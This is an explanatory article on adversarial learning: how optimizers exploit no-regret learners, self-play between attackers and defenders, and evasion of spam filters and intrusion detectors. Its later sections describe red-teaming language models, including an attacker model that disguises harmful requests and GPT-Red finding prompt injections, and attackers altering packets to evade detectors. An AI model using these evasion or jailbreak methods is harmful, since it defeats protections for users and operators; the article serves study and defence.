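An opponent who knows how a learner updates can plan around those updates. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between a *learner*, which runs a no-regret algorithm, and an *optimizer*, which plans ahead. Under mild conditions, the optimizer can earn almost its Stackelberg value $V$ per round by playing one fixed mixed strategy, because the learner eventually finds the best response to it. Against many common no-regret algorithms, the optimizer can earn much more by changing its strategy partway through the game.

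These algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past reward is well below another's. Formally, the learner plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ if its total is more than $\gamma T$ below another's, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as the run length $T$ grows. The class includes EXP3 and *multiplicative weights*, which raises the probability of each action exponentially with its total past reward.

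Deng and colleagues use the following game, with the optimizer's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus that shrinks towards zero in their proof.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it can't achieve this by commitment because the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Mid and the optimizer loses 2 per round. Otherwise, the learner's best response earns the optimizer at most 0 on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

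Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses nearly the same simplification and notes that a real mean-based learner shifts between actions more gradually. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimizer earns |
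|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The optimizer's play in the first half leaves Mid with a very low total. Mid becomes the best action as soon as the optimizer switches to Bottom, but its total takes another 500 rounds to recover. Until then, Right looks better to the learner. The optimizer earns 900 in all, and this approaches $T$, or 1,000, as the bonus shrinks.

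External regret doesn't reveal the problem, because the learner's payoffs add up to 0 and no fixed action would have earned more over the whole run. If a spam filter scores senders on their entire history, spammers could try a similar plan, sending harmless newsletters for six months and then switching to fraud.

This plan would not have worked against a learner that forgot old data. A learner that counts only the last 100 rounds would play Right for about 40 rounds after the switch, so the optimizer would earn about 80. Repeating the plan would lose the optimizer more than it gained, because the learner would keep playing Right while the optimizer played Top to rebuild a record of Top.

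A learner that adapts quickly can still be manipulated, as Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) point out in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*. Their example is projected online gradient ascent, which shifts its probabilities a little after every round towards the actions that would have had the highest payoffs. It has low external regret over every stretch of the run. Yet in one game with three actions per side, an optimizer that changes its action whenever the learner puts all its probability on one action gets about $T/2$, compared with a Stackelberg value of $T/3$.

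### Separate records for each action

A stronger kind of regret closes this gap. *Swap regret* compares the learner with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, such as playing Mid every time it played Right. If $b_t$ is the learner's action and $r_t(b)$ is the reward for action $b$ in round $t$, then

$$\text{SwapRegret}_T=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(\pi(b_t))-r_t(b_t)\big],$$

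where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. In the game above, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and Mid would have earned 1 more in each. Its swap regret is therefore 450, although its external regret is 0.

A *no-swap-regret* learner ensures that this quantity grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Hartline explains that such a learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it starts playing Right, the record for Right is empty. Mid would earn one point more than Right in every round from then on, so the learner soon switches to Mid and the optimizer starts losing 2 per round.

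Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can earn more than about $VT$ against a no-swap-regret learner. The optimizer's moves, averaged over all the rounds in which the learner played some action $b$, form a mixed strategy. The action $b$ must be close to a best response to that strategy, since otherwise the learner would have earned substantially more by replacing $b$ with another action in those rounds. By the definition of the Stackelberg value $V$, the optimizer therefore can't average much more than $V$ in those rounds. The same is true for each of the learner's actions, and so for the whole run.

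Low external regret is enough to protect the learner in two cases. If the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. In a *constant-sum* game, where the two payoffs always add to the same number, the learner's guarantee directly limits what the optimizer can earn. Neither result protects a mail provider that switches to whichever of two rules would have worked better last week, because its method does not have low external regret. Fikioris and colleagues note that in some games no deterministic learner is safe. In matching pennies, an optimizer that wins whenever the two coins differ can simulate a deterministic learner and win every round, although its Stackelberg value is 1/2.

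In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), Mansour, Mohri and colleagues show that low swap regret is also necessary. For any learner that can suffer a swap regret of $R$, they construct a game in which an optimizer earns at least $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value over the run.

The protection may take a long time to become useful. In an example from Hartline, the learner loses a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ by playing the action the optimizer wants. An average swap regret of $r$ then lets the optimizer gain up to $r/\varepsilon$ per round. Mansour and colleagues cite an algorithm whose swap regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ for $N$ actions. With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit on the optimizer's gain falls to 0.1 per round only after about 1.4 million rounds, ignoring constants.

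### Private information and budgets

Many learners know something their opponent doesn't. A buyer, for example, knows what an item is worth to them. Hartline describes earlier work showing that a seller can extract almost all of this value from a buyer who bids with a mean-based algorithm. Mansour and colleagues model such situations as *Bayesian games*, in which the learner has a private type that changes at random from round to round. They show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type does not prevent manipulation.

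Their solution, *polytope swap regret*, treats a complete plan, with one action for every type, as a single choice. Keeping this regret low limits the optimizer to its Stackelberg value, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of types, and the running time of their algorithm grows with the number of plans. With 3 actions and 20 types, there are about 3.5 billion plans.

Budgets also make learning difficult, because an advertiser's bidding program can't know whether to spend now or save for better opportunities. As a result, no algorithm can guarantee it low regret against every sequence of events. Fikioris and colleagues give an algorithm that still prevents manipulation and also learns well when the opponent's behaviour stays the same for long stretches. It forecasts the rewards and costs of each action and plays the best response that fits the budget. The forecasts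 must be accurate on average over the rounds in which they led to the same response, much as swap regret is measured separately for each action. With three actions per side and a budget of 0.1 per round, their bound on the optimizer's extra earnings is about 23,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

Advertising platforms use a much simpler rule. They multiply the advertiser's value for each ad slot by a single number, which they raise after underspending and lower after overspending. Fikioris and colleagues proved earlier that the simplest version of this rule also resists manipulation in second-price auctions (where the winner pays the second-highest bid), under a mild assumption about how the bidders' values vary. So not every practical update rule is easy to exploit, but the proof relies on the structure of the auction.

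### How hard it is to plan an attack

An optimizer facing a mean-based learner has to plan a whole sequence of moves, since each one changes the totals that determine the learner's later choices. This planning is fairly easy in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives an efficient way to compute the best plan against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, which is to play one mixed strategy throughout.

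Other games can be much harder. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient method can always find a near-optimal plan against multiplicative weights unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to a broad class of deterministic mean-based learners, even if the optimizer may use mixed strategies. On the hardest games, any efficient method falls short of the best plan by an amount proportional to $T$.

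This should give a defender little reassurance, because the hard games are artificial and the number of actions in them grows with the length of the run. An attacker also doesn't need the best plan. In the three-action game, playing Top for half the run and Bottom for the rest requires no computation and earns 900 more than the Stackelberg value.

An attacker who knows only that the learner has low external regret can earn about its Stackelberg value, but plans to earn more depend on the learner's update rule. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that relies on advice about which algorithm its opponent uses.

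### Choosing how fast to update

Frequent updates fix known flaws sooner. A provider that retrains its spam filter every two hours may fix a flaw the same day, while one that retrains monthly could leave it in place for weeks. But the faster schedule also lets spammers who change their messages weekly choose them based on the filter that retraining on those messages will produce. A slower provider can commit to a policy, as the bank does when it investigates half of all payments. Mini-batching makes a similar commitment by holding each action for a whole block.

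Which side leads depends on their relative speed. If scammers' software rewrites a blocked message immediately and the provider retrains its filter every two hours, the provider leads, whether it means to or not. Opponents may also choose their own speed. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides want to lead, each has a reason to wait for the other, which might prevent any interaction.

Updating slowly doesn't remove the danger of manipulation either, because a leader still has to learn which commitment is best. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), the follower knows how the leader learns and distorts its behaviour to misrepresent its private costs. If the total manipulation is capped, a simple learning rule achieves the best possible order of regret. In one example, the manipulation helps the leader by partly correcting a bias in the leader's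 estimates. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) describes earlier methods for finding the best commitment against an agent that forgets fairly quickly, but cites proofs that even approximating the Stackelberg value can be impossible when the agent is strategic or noisy.

An optimizer that faces several learning opponents may earn less than its Stackelberg value. In an example from *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022), two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The optimizer earns 1 from the first outcome and 0 from the second. The learners can settle on the second without any regret, which leaves the optimizer with 0 although its Stackelberg value is 1. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee that accounts for how the learners might coordinate.

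Most of these theorems describe systems far simpler than a commercial spam filter. Zrnic and colleagues assume that each side has a single best response and that losses change smoothly, which rules out spammers who switch abruptly from text to images. The results on swap regret assume a fixed table of payoffs and a short list of actions. For a provider choosing among 1,000 filter settings, the swap-regret bound takes about 690,000 rounds to fall to 0.1 per round, ignoring constants, which is about 13,000 years if the provider changes the setting once a week.

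## Training attackers and defenders against each other

The methods so far learn about opponents from live encounters, which takes time and can let real attackers do damage. A developer can instead train an agent before deployment through *self-play*, in which it competes against copies of itself, its past versions or rivals that are also learning. A mail provider could train a program to write spam that gets past its filter, retrain the filter on that spam, and repeat this thousands of times before any real spammer faces the new filter. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) credits self-play with successes in games from checkers and backgammon to Go and StarCraft II.

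### Why training can go in circles

Two learners can keep improving against each other without getting better at the game. Suppose an attacker plays rock and a defender plays scissors in rock-paper-scissors, and they take turns retraining against the other's latest policy. The defender switches to paper, the attacker to scissors, the defender to rock, the attacker to paper, the defender to scissors and the attacker to rock. Each of these six updates turns a certain loss into a certain win, but after the sixth, both players are back where they started.

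Over the full cycle, each player uses each move a third of the time, which is also the equilibrium of the game. The players' average behaviour is therefore unbeatable, even though every policy along the way is easy to beat. This match between the average and the equilibrium is partly luck. If a win with rock counted double, the learners would go through the same cycle, but the equilibrium would be 25 per cent rock, 50 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors. An opponent who always played rock would then gain a third of a point per round against the equal mixture.

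The averages reliably approach an equilibrium if the game is zero-sum and both learners have low external regret. Let $u(x,y)$ be the attacker's expected payoff, and the defender's loss, when they use mixed strategies $x$ and $y$. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average strategies over the run, and $\bar u$ the attacker's average payoff. If neither side's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, then

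$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\varepsilon\ \le\ \bar u\ \le\ \min_y u(\bar x,y)+\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no fixed attack would have earned more than $\varepsilon$ extra per round, and the right-hand inequality holds because no fixed defence would have saved more than $\varepsilon$ per round. Together they imply that an attacker who knows the defender's average strategy can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ more per round than at equilibrium. With an average regret of 0.01, this limit is 0.02 per round.

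The guarantee covers only the averages, and the latest policies may keep cycling. A developer who deploys the final *checkpoint* (the last saved version of a model) might therefore deploy the equivalent of "always rock".

### A simulated network intrusion

Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, observed both stable learning and oscillation in an early test of self-play for network security. Their simulated network consists of the attacker's computer, two intermediate machines and a data server, which the attacker must break into to win. In each round, the attacker either scans a machine or strengthens one of four types of attack on it, and breaks in once the attack is stronger than the matching defence. The defender strengthens one defence or improves one machine's ability to detect attacks. If a machine has a detection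 level of 3, a failed attack on it has a 3 in 10 chance of exposing the attacker and ending the game.

Against a fixed opponent, learning was stable and the resulting policies were mostly deterministic. The defender learned the fixed attacker's habits and protected whatever it was likely to attack next. When both sides learned at once, their final policies gave several actions substantial probability. Hammar and Stadler explain that an adaptive opponent can exploit a deterministic policy.

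The attacker's win rate settled after about 1,000 training iterations in two scenarios where the network began with strong defences. In a third scenario, where all the defences were weak, the win rate swung more and more widely over the 10,000 iterations. Hammar and Stadler conclude that the agents were overfitting to each other's current policies, even though some training opponents came from a pool of past policies that was expanded every 50 iterations. Weak defences may encourage cycling because the attacker can always turn to whichever machine the defender has neglected. The experiment used only four machines and five runs per scenario, so it shows that such oscillation can occur, but not how common it would be in a realistic network.

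### Five ways to treat a changing opponent

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five categories by how they handle opponents whose behaviour changes, from least to most sophisticated. The right-hand column applies these categories to training a defender.

| Category | How the learner treats its opponent | Example in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | As a fixed part of the environment | Train against one fixed attacker |
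| Forget | As something that changes, so old data lose their value | Train against the latest attacker |
| Respond to target opponents | As a member of a chosen class of opponents | Train against a pool or mixture of attackers |
| Learn opponent models | As something to predict from its past behaviour | Estimate the attacker's policy and respond to it |
| Theory of mind | As a player that is also modelling the learner | Anticipate how the attacker will respond |

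A defender trained without regard to adaptation is predictable, and one trained only against the latest attacker can get stuck in the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Most remedies for cycling prepare the defender for a target class of opponents. The simplest is to choose among policies at random, which works well if the developer knows the right probabilities. These are easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors, but a network defender has far too many possible policies to list.

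An *opponent pool* avoids the need for such a list. The developer saves past attackers and trains the defender against a sample of them, so the defender loses reward if it forgets how to stop an old attack. In *fictitious self-play*, each side learns a best response to the average of its opponent's past policies. The pool can also include special-purpose opponents. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar trained against past versions and "exploiters", agents that specialised in finding its weaknesses.

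*Policy Space Response Oracles*, or PSRO, chooses the mixture of opponents more carefully:

1. Each side keeps a list of policies.
2. The developer plays every attacker against every defender and records the results in a table.
3. From this table, the developer calculates an equilibrium mixture for each side.
4. Each side trains a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its list.

If both players start with only rock, they first add paper. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so they next add scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the process stops. In larger games, the table contains only policies that training has found, so an equilibrium among them may still be weak against a missing policy.

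Against a predictable opponent, a learner with an opponent model can earn more than an equilibrium strategy would, for example by playing paper against someone who favours rock. But the opponent may favour rock at first in order to switch to scissors later, as the optimizer does when it trains a no-regret learner and then changes its play. A learner with a theory of mind would anticipate the switch and play rock, although an opponent who expects this would play paper. This reasoning has no obvious stopping point, and the learner does well only if it correctly judges how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking.

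### Pools and mixtures in recent systems

Kumar and colleagues measured how much training against more past opponents reduces cycling. They used Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, a language model repeatedly modifies warriors to find one that does well against the champions of the previous $K$ rounds. They counted a cycle whenever warrior A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 10 reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent.

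Champions became better at fighting unfamiliar human-written warriors as the rounds went on, even when they trained against only the latest opponent ($K=1$). In those runs, though, the search in each round started from all the earlier champions, which would have preserved some of their skills. Training against a single fixed opponent worked much less well. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior to fight each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written warriors, 96 per cent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but an individual evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28 per cent on average.

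*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra et al., 2026) adapts PSRO to a contest between policies and environments, both written as Python programs by a language model. The model first writes several candidate policies for the newest environment, and the system keeps the best one. The system then tests every policy in every environment so far and calculates an equilibrium mixture of the policies. Finally, the model writes several new environments, and the system keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

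If policy $i$ has a success rate of $m_{ij}$ in environment $j$, the mixture gives policy $i$ a probability $p_i$ chosen to maximise the success rate in the worst environment:

$$p^{\star}=\arg\max_{p}\ \min_{j}\sum_i p_i\,m_{ij}.$$

Suppose one policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time in heavy traffic and 20 per cent in fog, while another succeeds 30 per cent of the time in traffic and 80 per cent in fog. The second policy has the better worst case, but it guarantees only 30 per cent. Choosing the first policy with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.58 guarantees about 55 per cent on average in either condition.

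In a simulated town not used in training, the equilibrium mixture scored 0.71 at driving, the latest policy alone scored 0.62, and an equal mixture of all policies scored 0.13. The gap between 0.71 and 0.62 could easily be chance, because these scores are averages over two runs that differed by a similar amount. In three unfamiliar mazes, the equilibrium mixture and the latest policy succeeded every time, while the equal mixture succeeded 62 to 86 per cent of the time. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore provide better evidence for weighting old policies carefully than for keeping them at all.

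*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes FAMOU, a system that also changes its tests as its players improve. A language model rewrites programs that play a three-a-side maritime version of capture the flag. Each new champion joins the pool of opponents that later programs play, and the system doubles the weight of whichever opponent the champion does worst against. Promising programs play 20 games against each opponent, because scores from three games barely correlated with scores from longer tests.

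After 400 iterations, FAMOU's programs won 62 per cent of games against five opponents they had not played before. Programs from ShinkaEvolve, which used a fixed set of test opponents, won 34 per cent. Against familiar opponents, ShinkaEvolve's programs did slightly better, winning 78 per cent to FAMOU's 74, so they had apparently overfitted to those opponents. FAMOU also used more computation, because Li and colleagues gave both systems the same number of iterations but did not equalise total computation.

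It is less clear how much the growing pool contributed. Removing it lowered a combined score of wins and margins from 0.521 to 0.450, but this was a single run and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Removing the longer tests lowered the score further, to 0.385. A FAMOU program came first in the hardware round-robin of a 2026 competition and third in simulation, which suggests its skills transfer to unfamiliar opponents. But the benchmark's opponents were fixed programs, so the 62 per cent doesn't indicate how FAMOU would fare against an opponent that adapted to it.

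### Safety training for language models

Developers also use self-play to make language models refuse harmful requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a simple request, harmful half of the time, and rewrites it to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender answers, and a separate judge model checks whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The defender loses reward for refusing harmless requests, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

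Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the judge would rate the defender's answer to every prompt as safe. A refusal scores 0 and harmful answers score less than 0, so a defender can guarantee an average of at least 0 by always refusing. If some prompt produced a score below 0 at equilibrium, the attacker could do better by always sending it, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and the judge may make mistakes. The reward used in the experiments has extra terms that aren't in the theorem.

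In the experiments, self-play worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. On one set of disguised harmful requests, a model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 74 per cent of the time before either kind of safety training. The rate fell to 51 per cent after training on fixed attacks and 37 per cent after self-play. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent when the defender was learning too.

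Self-play helped less against attacks unlike those in training. Each training attack was a single message, but another attack method, X-Teaming, plans a conversation over several messages. It succeeded against three models 76 to 88 per cent of the time before self-play and 62 to 80 per cent afterwards.

Later systems vary this design. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* also alternates one model between the two roles. A related approach, according to Zong and colleagues, replays past failures so that the model doesn't forget hard cases. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as well. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich, 2026) includes conversations with several messages and updates the attacker and defender in turn. Its defenders were about as safe as those from competing methods, but the attackers' tactics became less varied during training, so a learning defender is not always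 enough to keep attacks diverse.

The number of defenders may matter too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to find *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in content an agent reads that are meant to divert it from its user's task. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to probe each one and tailor its attacks. Training the final attacker, GPT-Red, took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's main models, making it the largest published safety-training run as of July 2026.

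Wallace and colleagues also tested for cycling by playing saved attackers against saved defenders from different stages of a smaller run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender, so they were not just cycling through old strategies. Their success rate dipped each time the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered as the attackers found another.

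OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Every human-written attack from that competition also failed. However, the human attacks were written in 2025 for older models, and GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on stronger attacks and types of task that it had held out of training, and the model resisted between about 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks.

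### Opponents that self-play misses

An agent can be extremely good at a game and still lose to an opponent that plays it badly. KataGo, a Go program that learned largely through self-play, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained specifically to beat it. One of them exploits mistakes KataGo makes with stones that form a closed loop, and it can win even when KataGo examines 10 million possibilities per move. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

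*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that such attackers won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, although amateurs easily beat the attackers. KataGo would beat those amateurs, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Self-play probably failed to expose the weakness because KataGo trained against strong players like itself, which gained little by steering games into these positions.

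KataGo's developer tried to repair the program by training it on positions from the attackers' games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an attacker given further training still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attacker and one other. The researchers then trained another attacker, which formed larger loops and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched much more deeply. The added training may have narrowed the range of successful attacks, but it had not removed the weakness by May 2024.

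Other games provide similar evidence. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that an agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The method excludes partners that merely sabotage the game. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that some agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to beat them, though this comparison used only one training run per agent.

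Win rates against training partners are therefore a poor measure of how easily an opponent could exploit an agent. A better test is to freeze the finished agent and train new attackers against it, preferably with many different settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 versions of one attack on each of six defences. The strongest 5 per cent of versions differed greatly between defences, so an attack that fails against one may work well against another. These attacks distorted what an agent observed instead of playing against it, but the same problem could affect tests with rival players.

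### The attackers that training can generate

Co-training prepares a defender only for attackers that the training process can generate. Hammar and Stadler's attacker can use four types of attack, so the defender trained against it can't learn to handle someone who phones an employee and asks for a password. GPT-Red could edit a single tool result or a small set of unprivileged files, which resembles many real attacks but excludes an attacker who controls several sources at once.

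Within those limits, the attacker's learning determines which attacks the defender faces. KataGo's self-play opponents could legally have played the moves that later defeated it, but self-play gave them no incentive to search for those moves. More computation helps only if it leads to different attacks, and an attacker that has settled on one successful tactic may keep repeating it. Opponent pools, exploiters and varied defenders all widen the range of attacks that training explores.

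The reward also limits what the attacker learns. If a judge model mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so the defender gets no practice in avoiding such answers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed, even though it found more successful attacks than human testers in their comparison.

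## Spam, fraud and network intrusion

Spammers, fraudsters and network intruders have been adapting to learning systems for more than two decades, and they can try attacks that no training process has generated. In many experiments, the emails or network traffic are real but a program plays the attacker. The results therefore show what an attacker could do under certain rules, which may differ from what real attackers do.

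### Spam as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues were the first to treat spam filtering formally as a game. They argued that methods for tracking drift were not enough, because those methods account for data that changes over time but not for data that changes in response to the classifier.

The filter uses *naive Bayes*, a standard method at the time. It scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 point for each added word. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold while losing the fewest points, and makes them if the loss is smaller than the gain from getting the message through. If a message is 5 above the threshold and the words most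 typical of legitimate mail each lower the total by 2, adding three of them will get it through.

A filter that knows all this can work backwards. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. The probability that a spam message arrives in the form $x'$ is then

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}).$$

The filter can block a message that looks harmless because it contains a few innocent words. It does so when spammers would turn many typical spam messages into exactly this one, which makes the sum of those messages' probabilities large.

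Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on real emails, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. A program simulated the spammer. The table shows how many spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam.

| What the spammer may do | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
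| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter blocked at most one legitimate message in each test, while the ordinary filter blocked two. This success depends on the strong assumptions that the filter is given exact information about what the spammer can do and at what cost, and that the spammer knows the filter's word scores but doesn't expect the filter to adapt. When both sides kept adapting, the adversary-aware filter still beat the ordinary one in every round, but its performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added innocent words, the next filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer then dropped them, which made them look innocent again.

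In 2005, a year after the paper appeared, real spammers broke the rules of this game by moving their text into images, which a filter that scores words can't read. The game also assumes that attackers know the word scores in advance, which Lowd and Meek criticised as unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering filters that add up scores, so attackers don't need to know the scores beforehand, and tested these methods on real spam data. Fraudsters can learn in a similar way. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which takes up the same game, gives the example of criminals who discover that one huge transaction attracts attention and make many small ones instead.

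### Network defenders and unfamiliar attackers

Defending a network takes a sequence of decisions, so researchers often use *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network represents the policy. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply it to computer security. In 23 of them, the training environment did not account for changes that the real task would involve, and in another 13 it accounted for only some. The most common omission was the behaviour of other actors, as when a defender trains against an attacker that never changes. The review excluded work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, so the problem may be less common in the field as a whole.

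McFadden and colleagues measured the effect in MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with 13 computers. Two scripted attackers try to reach a critical server. *B-line* heads straight for it, while *Meander* tries to take over the entire network on the way. The defender's best possible score is 0.

| Defender trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mix of both |
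|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| A mix of both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A defender trained against the B-line attacker did more than five times worse when it faced the Meander attacker. A defender trained against both did better than each specialist against the attacker that specialist had never seen, but worse against the one the specialist had trained on. McFadden and colleagues conclude that mixed training also works best against a mix of attackers. The evidence is weak, since the scores of −60.2 and −61.4 are well within each other's margin of error.

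Mixed training didn't improve the worst case either. The defender trained only against Meander scored −79.0 against its harder opponent, and the defender trained on both attackers scored −79.2 in its worst case. Choosing between these two defenders at random, with probability 0.68 for the Meander specialist and 0.32 for the mixed defender, would give an average score of about −67 against either attacker. The equilibrium mixtures in COvolve protect against the worst environment in a similar way.

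Changing who moves first also had a large effect. A defender trained only to move first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first lost much less from the switch, going from −15.8 to −21.0. When the order was random, it scored −18.3, against −24.6 for a defender trained on both orders, so training only on the harder condition worked better here than training on a mixture.

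Neither scripted attacker learns from the defender's behaviour. The scores therefore measure how badly a defender copes with an unfamiliar opponent. An attacker that searched for the defender's weaknesses might do more damage.

### Attackers that learn to evade a detector

Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Under Fire*, let both sides learn. Unlike Hammar and Stadler's self-play in an abstract network, their experiment uses recorded traffic. An attacking agent alters malicious packets, for example by changing the time-to-live value or the window size in the header, until a detector classifies them as harmless. The changes are meant to leave the attack working. A defending agent then chooses how to update the detector:

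- *Online learning* retrains on a small random sample of labelled packets.
- *Active learning* asks for labels on the packets the detector is least sure about.
- *Continual learning* retrains on a selection of typical and difficult packets.
- *Pseudo-labelling* treats the detector's own confident predictions as correct labels.

The two sides took turns over 120 batches of data. The CIC-IDS-2017 dataset contains five days of traffic from July 2017, and the ACI-IoT dataset contains five days of traffic from a network of household devices in 2023. The table gives the range of accuracy across three attack algorithms. The ACI-IoT figures are balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

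| Dataset | Before the first attack | After it | After the detector adapted | After a renewed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 96–98% | 64–69% | 92–96% | 76–78% |
| ACI-IoT | 93–98% | 68–70% | 80–86% | 66–68% |

On CIC-IDS-2017, adapting made the detector more resistant to the next attack. On ACI-IoT it didn't, and the detector was also less accurate before that attack than it had been originally. The abstract's main claim is that two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each raise accuracy by 30 per cent. That figure measures recovery from an attack that has already happened, not resistance to the next one.

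Pseudo-labelling gave the defender the lowest average reward, −4.7, compared with 0.2 for both active and online learning. This is probably because a packet that evades the detector can also receive a confident label of "harmless", so retraining reinforces the mistake. Rivas and colleagues point out a related weakness in active learning, which is that an overconfident detector flags too few packets as uncertain, so too few are sent for labelling. They recommend small random samples when time is short.

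*Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026) trained several attackers to use different strategies. Each attacker earned a reward for evading the detector, a bonus for altering packets in a consistent way, and a penalty if its alterations resembled the other attackers'. In the main experiment, four attackers took turns on the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset, and the defender retrained after each one.

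| Attacker | Accuracy before the attack | After the attack | On all data combined | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89% | 84% | 98% |
| 2 | 96% | 35% | 60% | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | 7% | 56% | 88% |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 45% | 92% |

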